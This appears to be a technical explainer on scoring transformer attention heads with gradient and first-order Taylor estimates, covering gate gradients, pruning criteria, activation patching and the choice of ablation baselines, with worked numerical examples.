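# Gradient and first-order Taylor estimates of attention head importance

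## What it means to score an attention head

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer has hundreds or thousands of heads. Researchers can delete many of them from a trained model with little loss of quality, while performance on a given task depends heavily on a few others. An importance score measures how much a head matters to the model. Engineers use these scores to decide which heads to remove to make a model smaller and faster. Interpretability researchers, who study how models arrive at their outputs, use them to find the heads behind a particular behaviour.

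The direct way to measure a head's importance is to remove it and measure how the output changes, which requires a separate run of the model for each head. A first-order Taylor estimate uses gradients to approximate these changes for all heads at once, but its error is sometimes negligible and sometimes larger than the change itself.

### Inside a head

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position. Each vector starts as an encoding of its token, and each layer computes an output from the vectors and adds it to them. At any depth, a vector therefore equals the original encoding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Attention layers, which consist of heads, alternate with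 feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position separately. Information therefore moves between positions only through the heads.

The standard design comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. To decide how much position $i$ should draw on position $j$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ and divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$. A softmax then turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

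$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

The head uses the weights to average the values, and a fourth matrix turns the average into a vector that fits the residual stream:

$$a_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

In models that write text from left to right, $j$ runs only over position $i$ and the positions before it.

Vaswani and colleagues concatenated the heads' averages and multiplied the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's average by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the results. The additive form is less efficient to run but easier to reason about, because each head contributes a separate term to the residual stream.

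### Importance as a change in a metric

Because the heads' outputs are summed, removing a head means deleting or replacing its term in the sum and running the later layers on the altered stream. The head's effect includes all the resulting changes in the later layers, however complicated.

It remains to choose a number to watch. This metric can be the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the right tokens, or something narrower, such as the gap between its scores for two candidate answers. Let $M(a)$ be the metric when the head produces its normal output $a$, and let $a'$ be the replacement. The effect of the replacement is

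$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a).$$

In an ablation, $a'$ is a fixed value, either zero or the head's average output. In activation patching, $a'$ is the output of the same head on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A head may carry the information that the text is English, that it states a fact about a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. Zeroing the head destroys all of this information. Replacing its output with the one from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so any shift in the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" reflects what the head does with the landmark. The prompt that shows the behaviour is called the clean prompt, and the one that supplies the replacement is called the corrupted prompt.

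Many experiments on head importance use the indirect object identification task (IOI), in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The usual metric is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied the task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The model's logit difference averages 3.56, and it prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. They traced most of this behaviour to a circuit, a connected subset of the model's parts, with 26 heads. Some of these, the name mover heads, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two others write in the opposite direction, so replacing what they send directly to the output raises the logit difference.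 A score for this task therefore has a sign as well as a size. $\Delta$ is negative for a head that raises the logit difference and positive for one that lowers it. With the loss as the metric, the signs are reversed.

### The cost of measuring every head

For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, a full sweep takes $L \times H$ evaluations, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 1,024 extra runs per prompt, and over a million if a researcher averages over 1,000 prompts. The 405-billion-parameter version has 126 layers of 128 heads, or 16,128 runs per prompt, each of them far more expensive. (In both models several heads share one set of keys and values. Each still has its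 own queries and its own output, so removing a single head still makes sense.)

The shortcut relies on backpropagation, the procedure that also trains these models. After an ordinary forward pass, a backward pass starts from the metric and applies the chain rule back through the layers. This gives the derivative of the metric with respect to every intermediate value, including every head's output. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the gradient version of activation patching, that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. A researcher can therefore estimate the effect of zeroing each of the 1,024 heads with the compute of about three forward passes in total. Patching needs one more forward pass to collect the activations on the other prompt.

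The gradient method saves more compute at finer levels of detail. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. The gradient method takes the equivalent of four, which makes it 30,000 times faster. Nanda concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions at once, then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter.

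Gradient scores take little compute, so they can also be used where ablations would be impractical. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, scored heads by gradients to prune them. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) uses their score and recomputes it over the full training set at every epoch to track how the heads' importance develops.

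### A straight line in place of a curve

The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ is a list of slopes, one for each number in the head's output. Each slope gives the rate at which the metric changes when that number moves a little and the others stay put. Let $\delta = a' - a$ be the displacement from the normal output to the replacement. The first-order estimate multiplies slope by distance and adds up:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta.$$

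When the replacement is zero, $\delta = -a$. The estimate is then the negative of the metric's derivative with respect to a gate, which is a multiplier on the head's output that normally equals 1.

A head's output may contain thousands of numbers, but the error of the estimate depends on a curve in one variable. Slide the output gradually from $a$ to $a'$ and plot the metric, $f(t) = M(a + t\delta)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The true effect is $f(1) - f(0)$. If the curve is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

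$$f(1) - f(0) = f'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\xi)$$

for some $\xi$ between 0 and 1. The term $f'(0)$ is the first-order estimate. The other term is the remainder, and it depends on how much the curve bends along the way.

For a hypothetical head with $f(t) = 3.5 - t - t^2$, replacing the output lowers the metric from 3.5 to 1.5, a true effect of −2. The slope at $t = 0$ is −1, so the linear estimate is −1, half the true effect. If the replacement were half as far away, the true effect would be −0.75 and the estimate −0.5. Halving the distance therefore cuts the error from 1 to 0.25, which is why a linear estimate works well for small displacements even when the curve bends.

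With many variables, the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, takes the place of $f''$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta),$$

with $H$ measured at the normal output. The leftover $\Phi$ grows at most with the cube of the displacement, provided the Hessian does not change too abruptly between $a$ and $a'$.

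A second invented head shows why that proviso matters. Its curve is a smooth step, $f(t) = 4/(1 + e^{10(t - 0.5)})$. The metric stays near 4 at first, drops steeply around the halfway point, and ends near 0, so the true effect is −3.95. The slope at the start is only −0.27, which makes the head look unimportant. Adding the second-order term brings the estimate to only −1.58, because the curvature at the start gives little information about the steep drop halfway along. A softmax can produce such a step when it is saturated, meaning that one attention weight is so close to 1 that small changes hardly move it.

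*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) gave an early argument for ignoring the remainder in image networks, mainly because calculating it takes a lot of computation, and partly because the ReLU, which is linear on either side of zero, tends to keep second-order terms small. The second reason is weaker for attention heads, because their outputs feed into the softmaxes of later heads and into normalisation steps that rescale the whole residual stream, both of which are curved functions.

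In a transformer, one head usually supplies a small part of the residual stream, so replacing its output changes the input to later layers only slightly, which favours a linear estimate. In Nanda's comparison on IOI in GPT-2 small, the estimates matched real patching well for head outputs and badly for the entire residual stream. Results for larger models are more mixed. Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error varied by task, from about 20% on IOI to 53% on a factual recall task.

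### Pruning and interpretation

How much such an error matters depends on what the score is for. Someone pruning a model wants to find a set of heads they can remove together. With 1,024 heads there are $2^{1024}$ possible sets, too many to test. Molchanov and colleagues faced the same problem with the 4,224 feature maps of an image network, and settled for a greedy procedure that repeatedly removes the unit with the lowest score, retrains briefly and scores the remaining units again. Since the goal is a smaller model that works well, the scores can all be off by the same factor, as long as the dispensable heads score lowest.

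An interpretability researcher wants to know the true effect of each head. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient estimate as a filter, sorting components by estimated effect and then checking them with real patching, starting from the top. An unimportant head with a high estimate wastes only one run, but an important head with an estimate near zero (a false negative) may be so far down the list that the researcher never checks it.

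Even the exact effect of removing each head alone can be a poor guide to pruning. Suppose two heads both copy "Mary" to the output, and either one is enough. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so each has a true effect of zero, but the model fails if both are removed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such arrangements as OR gates. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where backup name mover heads take over the copying only when the regular name movers are gone. Such self-repair is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the rest of the model made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so an ablation would still detect the other 30%.

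Michel and colleagues found this gap between single and joint removal in a translation model. When they removed the 96 self-attention heads of its encoder (the part that processes the source sentence) one at a time, only 8 removals significantly changed BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and 4 of those improved it. But when they pruned heads cumulatively across the whole model, in order of gradient score, they could remove only about 20% before quality dropped. In BERT, a model for language understanding, the limit was about 40%.

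They also tried pruning in the order of the measured single-head effects, and this did worse than the gradient order. An exact measurement of each head's own effect therefore need not give the best pruning order. The comparison does not establish that gradients detect redundancy, because the two orders were also based on different quantities. The measured effects were changes in BLEU or accuracy, whereas the gradient score tracks the loss and ignores the sign of each example's contribution.

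A similar gap exists in interpretability when a researcher moves from single heads to a circuit. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) note in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that accurate estimates of isolated effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit, meaning one that still reproduces the behaviour when the researcher intervenes on many components at once.

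## Computing a score for every head from one backward pass

A widely used gradient score for heads comes from Michel and colleagues. They multiply the output of each head $h$ by a gate $\xi_h$, the same at every token position, so that an attention layer adds $\sum_h \xi_h a_h$ to the residual stream. Setting a gate to 0 deletes its head. The raw score is the average size of the gate gradient over examples $x$:

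$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| \quad \text{at } \xi = 1.$$

To compute it, they run an example through the model, backpropagate the loss $\mathcal{L}$ to the gates and take the absolute value of each gate's gradient. They average these values over the training data or a part of it (for the translation model, the news test sets of 2009 to 2012). Taking absolute values first keeps gradients with opposite signs from canceling in the average. They then divide each score by the L2 norm of the scores in its layer. The gates stay at 1 throughout and are there only so that the loss can be differentiated with respect to them.

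### What the gate gradient measures

A gate has no effect on its own head's input, which comes from earlier layers. It only scales what the head writes. Let $u_{h,i} = \xi_h a_{h,i}$ be the gated output of head $h$ at position $i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_i \frac{\partial u_{h,i}}{\partial \xi_h} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_{h,i}} = \sum_i a_{h,i} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{h,i}},$$

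where the last step uses the fact that $u$ and $a$ coincide when the gate is 1. The gate gradient is therefore the inner product of the head's output and the loss gradient at that output, summed over positions.

The first-order estimate of the change in loss from zeroing the head is minus the gate gradient. If the gradient is negative, increasing the gate would lower the loss, so removing the head should raise it.

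The heads of a layer all add their outputs to the same sum, so the loss gradient $g_i$ at position $i$ is the same for every head. In a toy model with one position and a residual stream of two numbers, each head's gate gradient is the dot product of its output with $g$. If $g = (0.2, -0.1)$, a head that writes $(-1, 3)$ has a gate gradient of $-0.2 - 0.3 = -0.5$, so removing it should raise the loss by about 0.5. Another head in the layer writes $(2, 4)$, a longer vector, but its gate gradient is $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$ because its output is perpendicular to $g$.

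One backward pass can handle a whole batch of examples. But if the examples share a gate, its gradient is the sum over the batch, and the absolute value of each example's gradient cannot be recovered from that sum. Giving each example its own copy of the gates solves this, because the examples do not affect each other's losses.

Michel and colleagues note that the procedure is no slower than training. It can take slightly less computation, because it does not need gradients for the weights. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, freeze the weights and take gradients only with respect to the gates. The backward pass still needs the activations in memory. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) identifies gradient computation and memory as the remaining overhead of first-order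 pruning scores.

### From Skeletonization to Taylor pruning

The gate was in use thirty years before it was applied to attention heads. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1989) defined the relevance of a unit in a neural network as the error without the unit minus the error with it. Measuring this takes a pass through the training set for every unit, so they estimated it instead. They gave each unit an "attentional strength" (unrelated to attention in transformers), a multiplier that is normally 1, and estimated relevance as minus the derivative of the error with respect to this multiplier, evaluated at 1.

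In a small network that needed only one of its four inputs to solve its task, removing that input raised the error by 5.36, but the derivative-based estimate of the rise was only 0.46. For the other three inputs, the actual and predicted changes were both close to zero, so the estimate identified the right input but gave less than a tenth of its effect.

Mozer and Smolensky also found that the choice of error function can reverse a ranking. In another network, one hidden unit handled a rule that covered 15 of the 16 input patterns, and a second unit handled the exception. The absolute error gave the rule unit a score of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17, while the squared error gave them 0.029 and 0.033. The order reversed because the slope of the squared error shrinks as the output approaches its target, and the network had learned the 15 regular patterns better than the exception. They therefore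 kept the squared error for training and used the absolute error for scoring.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, scored individual weights with the second-order term of the Taylor series. They dropped the first-order term because training ends at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. They also ignored interactions between weights and all terms beyond the second order. The score for a weight $w_k$ is then $\tfrac{1}{2} h_{kk} w_k^2$, where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 parameters, the sum of these scores matched the actual rise in error until about 800 parameters had been removed, after which the neglected terms became too large.

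In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues brought back the first-order term for image networks. They argued that a gradient can average to zero over the training set even when it is far from zero on individual examples, and that its average absolute value is then still informative. Their criterion multiplies each activation in a feature map by its gradient, averages the products over the map, takes the absolute value for each example and then averages over examples. Apart from a factor for the size of the map, this is the score that Michel and colleagues later applied to heads. Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long to compute in Molchanov and colleagues' implementation, although they grant that a better implementation might take only 50% longer.

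For comparison, they removed each feature map of an image classifier in turn and ranked the maps by the change in loss. They call this ranking the oracle because no criterion that scores maps one at a time can do better at a single pruning step. The Taylor criterion was a better guide to pruning than the size of the weights or activations.

Three years later, in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) squared the estimate instead of taking its absolute value. On large image classifiers, they found a Spearman correlation of over 93% between estimated and measured importance, which they call a large improvement over earlier criteria, including the one from 2016. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores, so it would stay high even if every estimate were ten times too small, like the one for the key input in Mozer and Smolensky's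 network. They also tested image filters, not attention heads.

### Equivalent ways to compute it

Papers define the head score using different quantities, but several of these definitions give exactly the same number. If a head's output is proportional to some quantity $Q$ when everything else is fixed, multiplying $Q$ by a gate has the same effect as multiplying the output by that gate. The inner product of $Q$ and its gradient therefore equals the gate gradient.

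The head's weighted average of the values, $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, is one such quantity, because the output is $W_O z_i$. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) write the score in this form in *Entropy Meets Importance*. This form is convenient because most code computes these averages separately for each head before combining them in one large matrix multiplication.

The attention weights work too. With the values fixed, the loss gradient at one attention weight is $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial A_{ij} = g_i \cdot W_O v_j$, and therefore

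$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = \sum_i g_i \cdot W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j = \sum_i g_i \cdot a_i.$$

This version splits the gate gradient into one term for each pair of positions, so a researcher can see which connections account for a head's score. The gradient has to be with respect to the attention weights, after the softmax. The same product taken at the softmax's inputs would estimate the effect of setting those inputs to zero, which would make the head attend equally to every unmasked position rather than remove the head.

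Choi and colleagues object that the score ignores the attention pattern, because a head that focuses on one token and a head that spreads its attention widely can get similar scores. The identity above shows that the pattern does affect the score, but only through the head's output. That is enough to predict the effect of removing the head, since later layers receive nothing else from it. The pattern may still help in choosing which heads to prune. When Choi and colleagues combined the gate score with a measure of attention concentration, model quality improved by up to 15.2% over the gate score alone, although they tuned the balance between the two for each task and compression level.

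Yang, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient-based Intra-attention Pruning on Pre-trained Language Models*, use the weights of the output projection $W_O$. For a single example, the gradient at these weights is $\sum_i g_i z_i^\top$. Multiplying it entry by entry with $W_O$ and adding up gives $\sum_i g_i \cdot W_O z_i$, which is again the gate gradient. (In their 2019 paper, Molchanov and colleagues derived the corresponding identity for a gate placed after an image filter.)

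All examples in a batch share the same weights, so an ordinary backward pass returns one weight gradient for the whole batch. The product of the weights and this gradient is the gate gradient summed over the batch. If a head's gate gradients on two examples are 0.3 and −0.3, the weight form gives 0, while the score of Michel and colleagues is 0.3. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the weight form computed over the full training set would be zero for every head. The formula of Yang and colleagues takes the absolute value before averaging over examples, so following it exactly requires a separate weight gradient for each example.

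### Formulas that give a different score

A "Taylor" score in a recent paper need not be the gate gradient at all. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) defines Taylor importance for a neuron as

$$\sum_j \left| w_j \, \mathbb{E}_x \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial w_j} \right|,$$

with the absolute value taken separately for each weight. Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, score heads in a similar way. They multiply each weight in a head's query, key and value matrices by its gradient, take absolute values and average.

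The gate gradient and the weight-by-weight score can differ greatly. If a neuron has two weights whose products with their gradients are 0.5 and −0.5, shrinking both together leaves the loss unchanged to first order, so the gate gradient is 0, but the weight-by-weight score is 1. For heads, the scores also differ because setting the query or key matrix to zero makes all the dot products zero, so the head averages over all positions instead of disappearing. The query and key terms in Gabetni and colleagues' score therefore relate to flattening the head's attention, and only the value terms relate to deleting its output.

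In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues found that the summed form correlated very poorly with measured importance for large groups of weights. They attributed this to the average gradient approaching zero at the end of training. When they had no gates, they instead scored each weight separately, squaring the product of the weight and its gradient before summing. This score can rank units well, but it doesn't estimate how much removing a unit would change the loss. Taking a separate gate gradient for each example avoids the vanishing average and still estimates that change.

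Some formulas leave out the activation. *Pruning for Performance* (Do, Saran and colleagues, 2025) cites Michel and colleagues but gives the score as only the average absolute gradient at the head's output. This measures how strongly the loss would react to a change in the output, however small that output is. If the output is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, all heads in a layer share the same gradient and would get the same score. If it is the attention-weighted average of value vectors before $W_O$, the gradient differs between heads, but a head with an output near zero could still rank first.

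Do and colleagues used their score to prune a multilingual version of BERT for classifying idioms and metaphors in Konkani, a language of western India. They removed the 12 heads, out of 144, that scored zero. Accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.83 on idioms and fell from 0.88 to 0.78 on metaphors. The metaphor test set had only 40 sentences, so the drop amounts to about four sentences and is weak evidence that the zero scores were wrong.

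Each gate also has to act on a single head. Lu and colleagues describe cutting an attention layer's output into equal slices, one per head, and gating each slice. They do this after the output projection has mixed the heads, so each slice contains part of every head's contribution. The slices' gate gradients add up to the same total as those of the real heads, because both sums equal the inner product of $g$ and the layer's full output, but the total is divided incorrectly among the heads. Their method, which these scores help to illustrate, rescales heads before the projection, where each multiplier acts on a single head.

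### Normalising by layer

After averaging over examples, Michel and colleagues rescale the scores within each layer:

$$\hat{I}_h = \frac{I_h}{\sqrt{\sum_{h'} I_{h'}^2}},$$

where $h'$ runs over the heads of the same layer. They took this step from the 2016 paper of Molchanov and colleagues, who introduced it because the scale of some pruning criteria varies with depth.

Normalising scores within each layer preserves the order of the heads in that layer but can completely change the order across layers. Suppose that one layer has two heads with raw scores of 0.30 and 0.40, and another has two with 0.03 and 0.04. By raw score, both heads of the second layer should be pruned first. After normalisation, each layer has scores of 0.6 and 0.8, which removes the tenfold difference between them. The normalised scores therefore can't be used to distinguish a layer whose heads are all dispensable from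 one whose heads are all essential.

In their 2019 paper, Molchanov and colleagues criticised the normalisation for assuming that all layers are equally important. They also report that it fails in networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. A transformer's residual stream consists of such connections. The gate gradient also needs less rescaling than other criteria, since it estimates a change in loss in every layer. Normalisation could still help if the linear estimate were systematically too small in some layers, but then the best correction would depend on the error in each layer and not on the size of its scores.

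Gabetni and colleagues scored the heads in CLIP, a model with one transformer for images and another for text. In all but the first three layers, the image heads scored consistently higher than the text heads. The team judged the two sets of scores not comparable and pruned only the image heads. Because their score adds up an absolute value for each weight, the gap may partly reflect differences between the two networks' weights and gradients rather than the effect of removing heads.

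Lu and colleagues divide each score either by the sum for its layer or by the sum for the whole model. The first has the same drawback as the L2 norm, but the second preserves the ranking because it divides every score by the same number.

### An example with the logistic loss

A correctly computed gate gradient can still be far from the true effect, even in a model with no later layers. Suppose that a model has to choose between two answers, and let $z$ be its logit difference in favour of the right one. The usual loss is $\mathcal{L} = \log(1 + e^{-z})$. One head adds 2 to the logit difference and everything else adds 1, so $z = 1 + 2\xi$. The gate gradient at $\xi = 1$, where $z = 3$, is

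$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\xi} = -\frac{2}{1 + e^{z}} = -\frac{2}{1 + e^{3}} \approx -0.095.$$

The estimate is that removing the head raises the loss by 0.095. In fact, removal lowers $z$ to 1, and the loss rises by

$$\log(1 + e^{-1}) - \log(1 + e^{-3}) \approx 0.265,$$

nearly three times as much. With $z$ itself as the metric, the derivative is 2 and removal lowers $z$ by exactly 2, so the estimate has no error.

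The loss is nearly flat at $z = 3$, where the model is already fairly confident, and gets steeper as $z$ falls. Because the curve bends upwards everywhere, its tangent lies below it. The linear estimate therefore understates the damage from removing a helpful head and overstates the benefit from removing a harmful one. For example, suppose a harmful head gives $z = 5 - 2\xi$. The model again starts at $z = 3$, and the gate gradient is 0.095, so the linear estimate is that removing the head lowers the loss by 0.095. The true reduction is only 0.042. The two gate gradients have the same absolute value, but removing the helpful head changes the loss about six times as much.

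The score also depends on the model's confidence. If the rest of the model contributes 5 instead of 1, the helpful head still adds 2 to the logit difference, but its gate gradient shrinks about 50-fold, to roughly −0.002. Examples on which the model is unsure or wrong therefore dominate the average, much as the single exception dominated the squared-error scores in Mozer and Smolensky's network.

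We can bound the error in advance. The second derivative of this loss with respect to $z$ is never more than $\tfrac{1}{4}$, so the remainder for a change of 2 is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 2^2 = 0.5$, and the true rise must lie between 0.095 and 0.595. Choi and colleagues prove a similar bound for removing any set of heads. Their bound is the sum of the heads' gate scores plus a multiple of the heads' squared output sizes. To calculate that multiple, they treat the output projection as if it led straight to the model's logits.

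Using the logit difference as the metric removes only the curvature that comes from the loss. In a full transformer, the later layers still make the logit difference a nonlinear function of the gate.

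## Choosing what a removed head is replaced with

The gate gradient estimates what happens when zeros take the place of a head's output. Zero is only one possible baseline, the value that stands in for the removed output. Let $a_i$ be the head's normal output at position $i$, $g_i$ the gradient of the metric at that output, and $b_i$ the baseline. The first-order estimate of the change in the metric is

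$$\hat\Delta_b = \sum_i (b_i - a_i)\cdot g_i.$$

With $b_i = 0$, this is minus the gate gradient. The score of Michel and colleagues therefore assumes a zero baseline, although they describe it as the model's sensitivity to the gate. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) derives a similar score for image networks by explicitly setting an activation to 0 in the Taylor expansion of the loss. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among the choices that ablation studies often leave implicit.

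A gate can also have a baseline other than zero. If the head contributes $b_i + \xi(a_i - b_i)$, then closing the gate leaves $b_i$, and the estimate above is the negative of the derivative at $\xi = 1$. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses gates of this form to search for circuits.

### One gradient, several scores

The gradient comes from the unmodified run, so it does not depend on the baseline. A researcher who stores $a_i$ and $g_i$ for each example can compute the zero, mean and patched versions of the estimate from the same backward pass. The only extra computation is collecting the baselines, which for the mean requires forward passes over a set of reference inputs.

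Suppose a head outputs a single number, 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half, and the gradient is always 0.5.

| Baseline | Displacements | Estimated changes | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4, −6 | −2, −3 | 2.5 |
| Mean (5) | +1, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 |
| The other input's value | +2, −2 | +1, −1 | 1 |

If the metric is exactly linear in the head's output, all three scores are correct, and they differ because the interventions differ. One score cannot be recovered from another after averaging, because each example's displacement has to enter before the absolute value is taken.

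Different baselines can share one backward pass only if the gradient is taken at the head's normal output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that gradients taken at the midpoint between the original and patched values closely estimate the effect of patching at the position where the model produces its answer. The midpoint changes with the baseline, so each baseline would need its own backward pass. A researcher who starts from the corrupted prompt and patches in clean values also needs a separate backward pass, because the gradient then has to come from the corrupted run.

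### Heads that mainly add a constant

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean over a reference dataset and the deviation from that mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Correspondingly, the zero-baseline estimate contains a term $-\sum_i \mu_i \cdot g_i$ for the mean output $\mu_i$ that the mean-baseline estimate lacks.

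Suppose one head always outputs 5, another outputs 2 or −2 with equal probability, and the gradient is 0.5 for both. With a zero baseline, the constant head scores 2.5 and the varying head scores 1. With a mean baseline, the constant head scores 0 and the varying head still scores 1, so the ranking reverses. The constant head carries no information about the input, but later layers may depend on the 5 it adds.

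*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives this as a reason for preferring mean ablation. In a small transformer that had learned to continue numerical sequences, mean-ablating the first layer's heads raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that the heads' outputs hardly depend on their inputs. The result directly supports only the weaker conclusion that any variation in those outputs matters little for this task.

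Part of a head's constant output can depend on where the model stores a bias. In models such as GPT-2, each head adds a learned bias $b_V$ to its values. The attention weights at a position sum to 1, so this bias adds exactly $W_O b_V$ to the head's output on every input. If an engineer deleted it from the head and added $W_O b_V$ to the bias of the whole attention layer, the model would compute the same function, but the head's gate gradient would change by $\sum_i g_i \cdot W_O b_V$. The displacement of the head's output from its mean would stay the same. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda remark that an activation of zero has no special meaning.

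### Zero, the mean and actual pruning

Replacing a head's output with zero is useful because it matches what happens when an engineer deletes the head and changes nothing else. The result depends on whether a constant is stored inside the head or elsewhere in the model, but this is appropriate when measuring deletion, which also removes any constant stored in the head. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation for this reason, to measure how benchmark performance changes when a group of heads is switched off. It does not treat the result as a faithful estimate of the heads' normal role.

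Zero can be a poor replacement because later layers may never have received such an input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zeros are typically outside the normal range of activations unless training included some form of layer dropout, which randomly switches layers off. Zeroing an irrelevant head can therefore disturb a relevant one in a later layer. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes this effect in models cut down to the parts needed for one task. The smaller model had to keep more components to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

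Dropout during training would make zero a more natural baseline, because later layers would learn to treat a zero as missing information. But *Optimal ablation for interpretability* warns that dropout also encourages redundancy, which spreads each behaviour over more components and makes it harder to locate.

Pruning can also replace a unit with a nonzero constant. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (Evci, 2018) argues that zero replacement misjudges the importance of a unit with a constant output, since adding that constant to the next layer's bias allows the unit to be removed without changing the network's output. Evci therefore scored units in small image networks by the absolute value of (mean − output) × gradient. The code subtracts the means during the forward pass and multiplies by the gradients during the backward pass.

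*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) proves that this folding is exact whenever the next operation is affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a bias, as an attention layer's output projection is. If $\mu$ is a head's mean output before projection, an engineer can delete the head and add $W_O\mu$ to the layer's bias. The resulting model is as small as one in which the head is replaced with zero, apart from a bias vector if the layer had none. This works when all positions share a single mean, since a separate mean for each position would need a separate bias for each.

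Fine-tuning after pruning can make the choice of replacement less important. Asiaee pruned feed-forward units in the last block of a small image transformer and then fine-tuned it. Every method, including random pruning, ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62% accuracy.

Zero and mean ablation can also give similar results without retraining. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with means. The difference was smaller than the standard deviation over data samples. But the study used zero ablation throughout its main work, and results from five top-ranked heads provide little evidence about heads whose output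 is mostly constant.

### The mean depends on the data

A mean baseline is fully defined only when the researcher states which inputs are averaged. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation deletes the information that varies across these inputs and keeps what they share. If they are all IOI sentences, the mean can still indicate that the next word should be a name. An average over general text would lose most of that information.

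*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studied how a language model assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records. It replaced each head's output with the mean over all positions in a single record and the model's reasoning about it. Li and Janson instead averaged over 20,000 prompts, separately for each position. Prompts in the IOI task vary in length, and if only one prompt reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, so the replacement removes nothing. Li and Janson therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

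### Patched values

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use patched values in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because the head could produce them. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution using such values, so their definition excludes zeros and means.

Patching isolates whatever differs between the two prompts, as in the Colosseum and Louvre example. A head that only establishes that the sentence is about a place produces nearly the same output on both, so its displacement and score are close to zero, even if the model depends on it heavily. In a model that reads from left to right, the displacement is exactly zero at every position before the first difference between the prompts.

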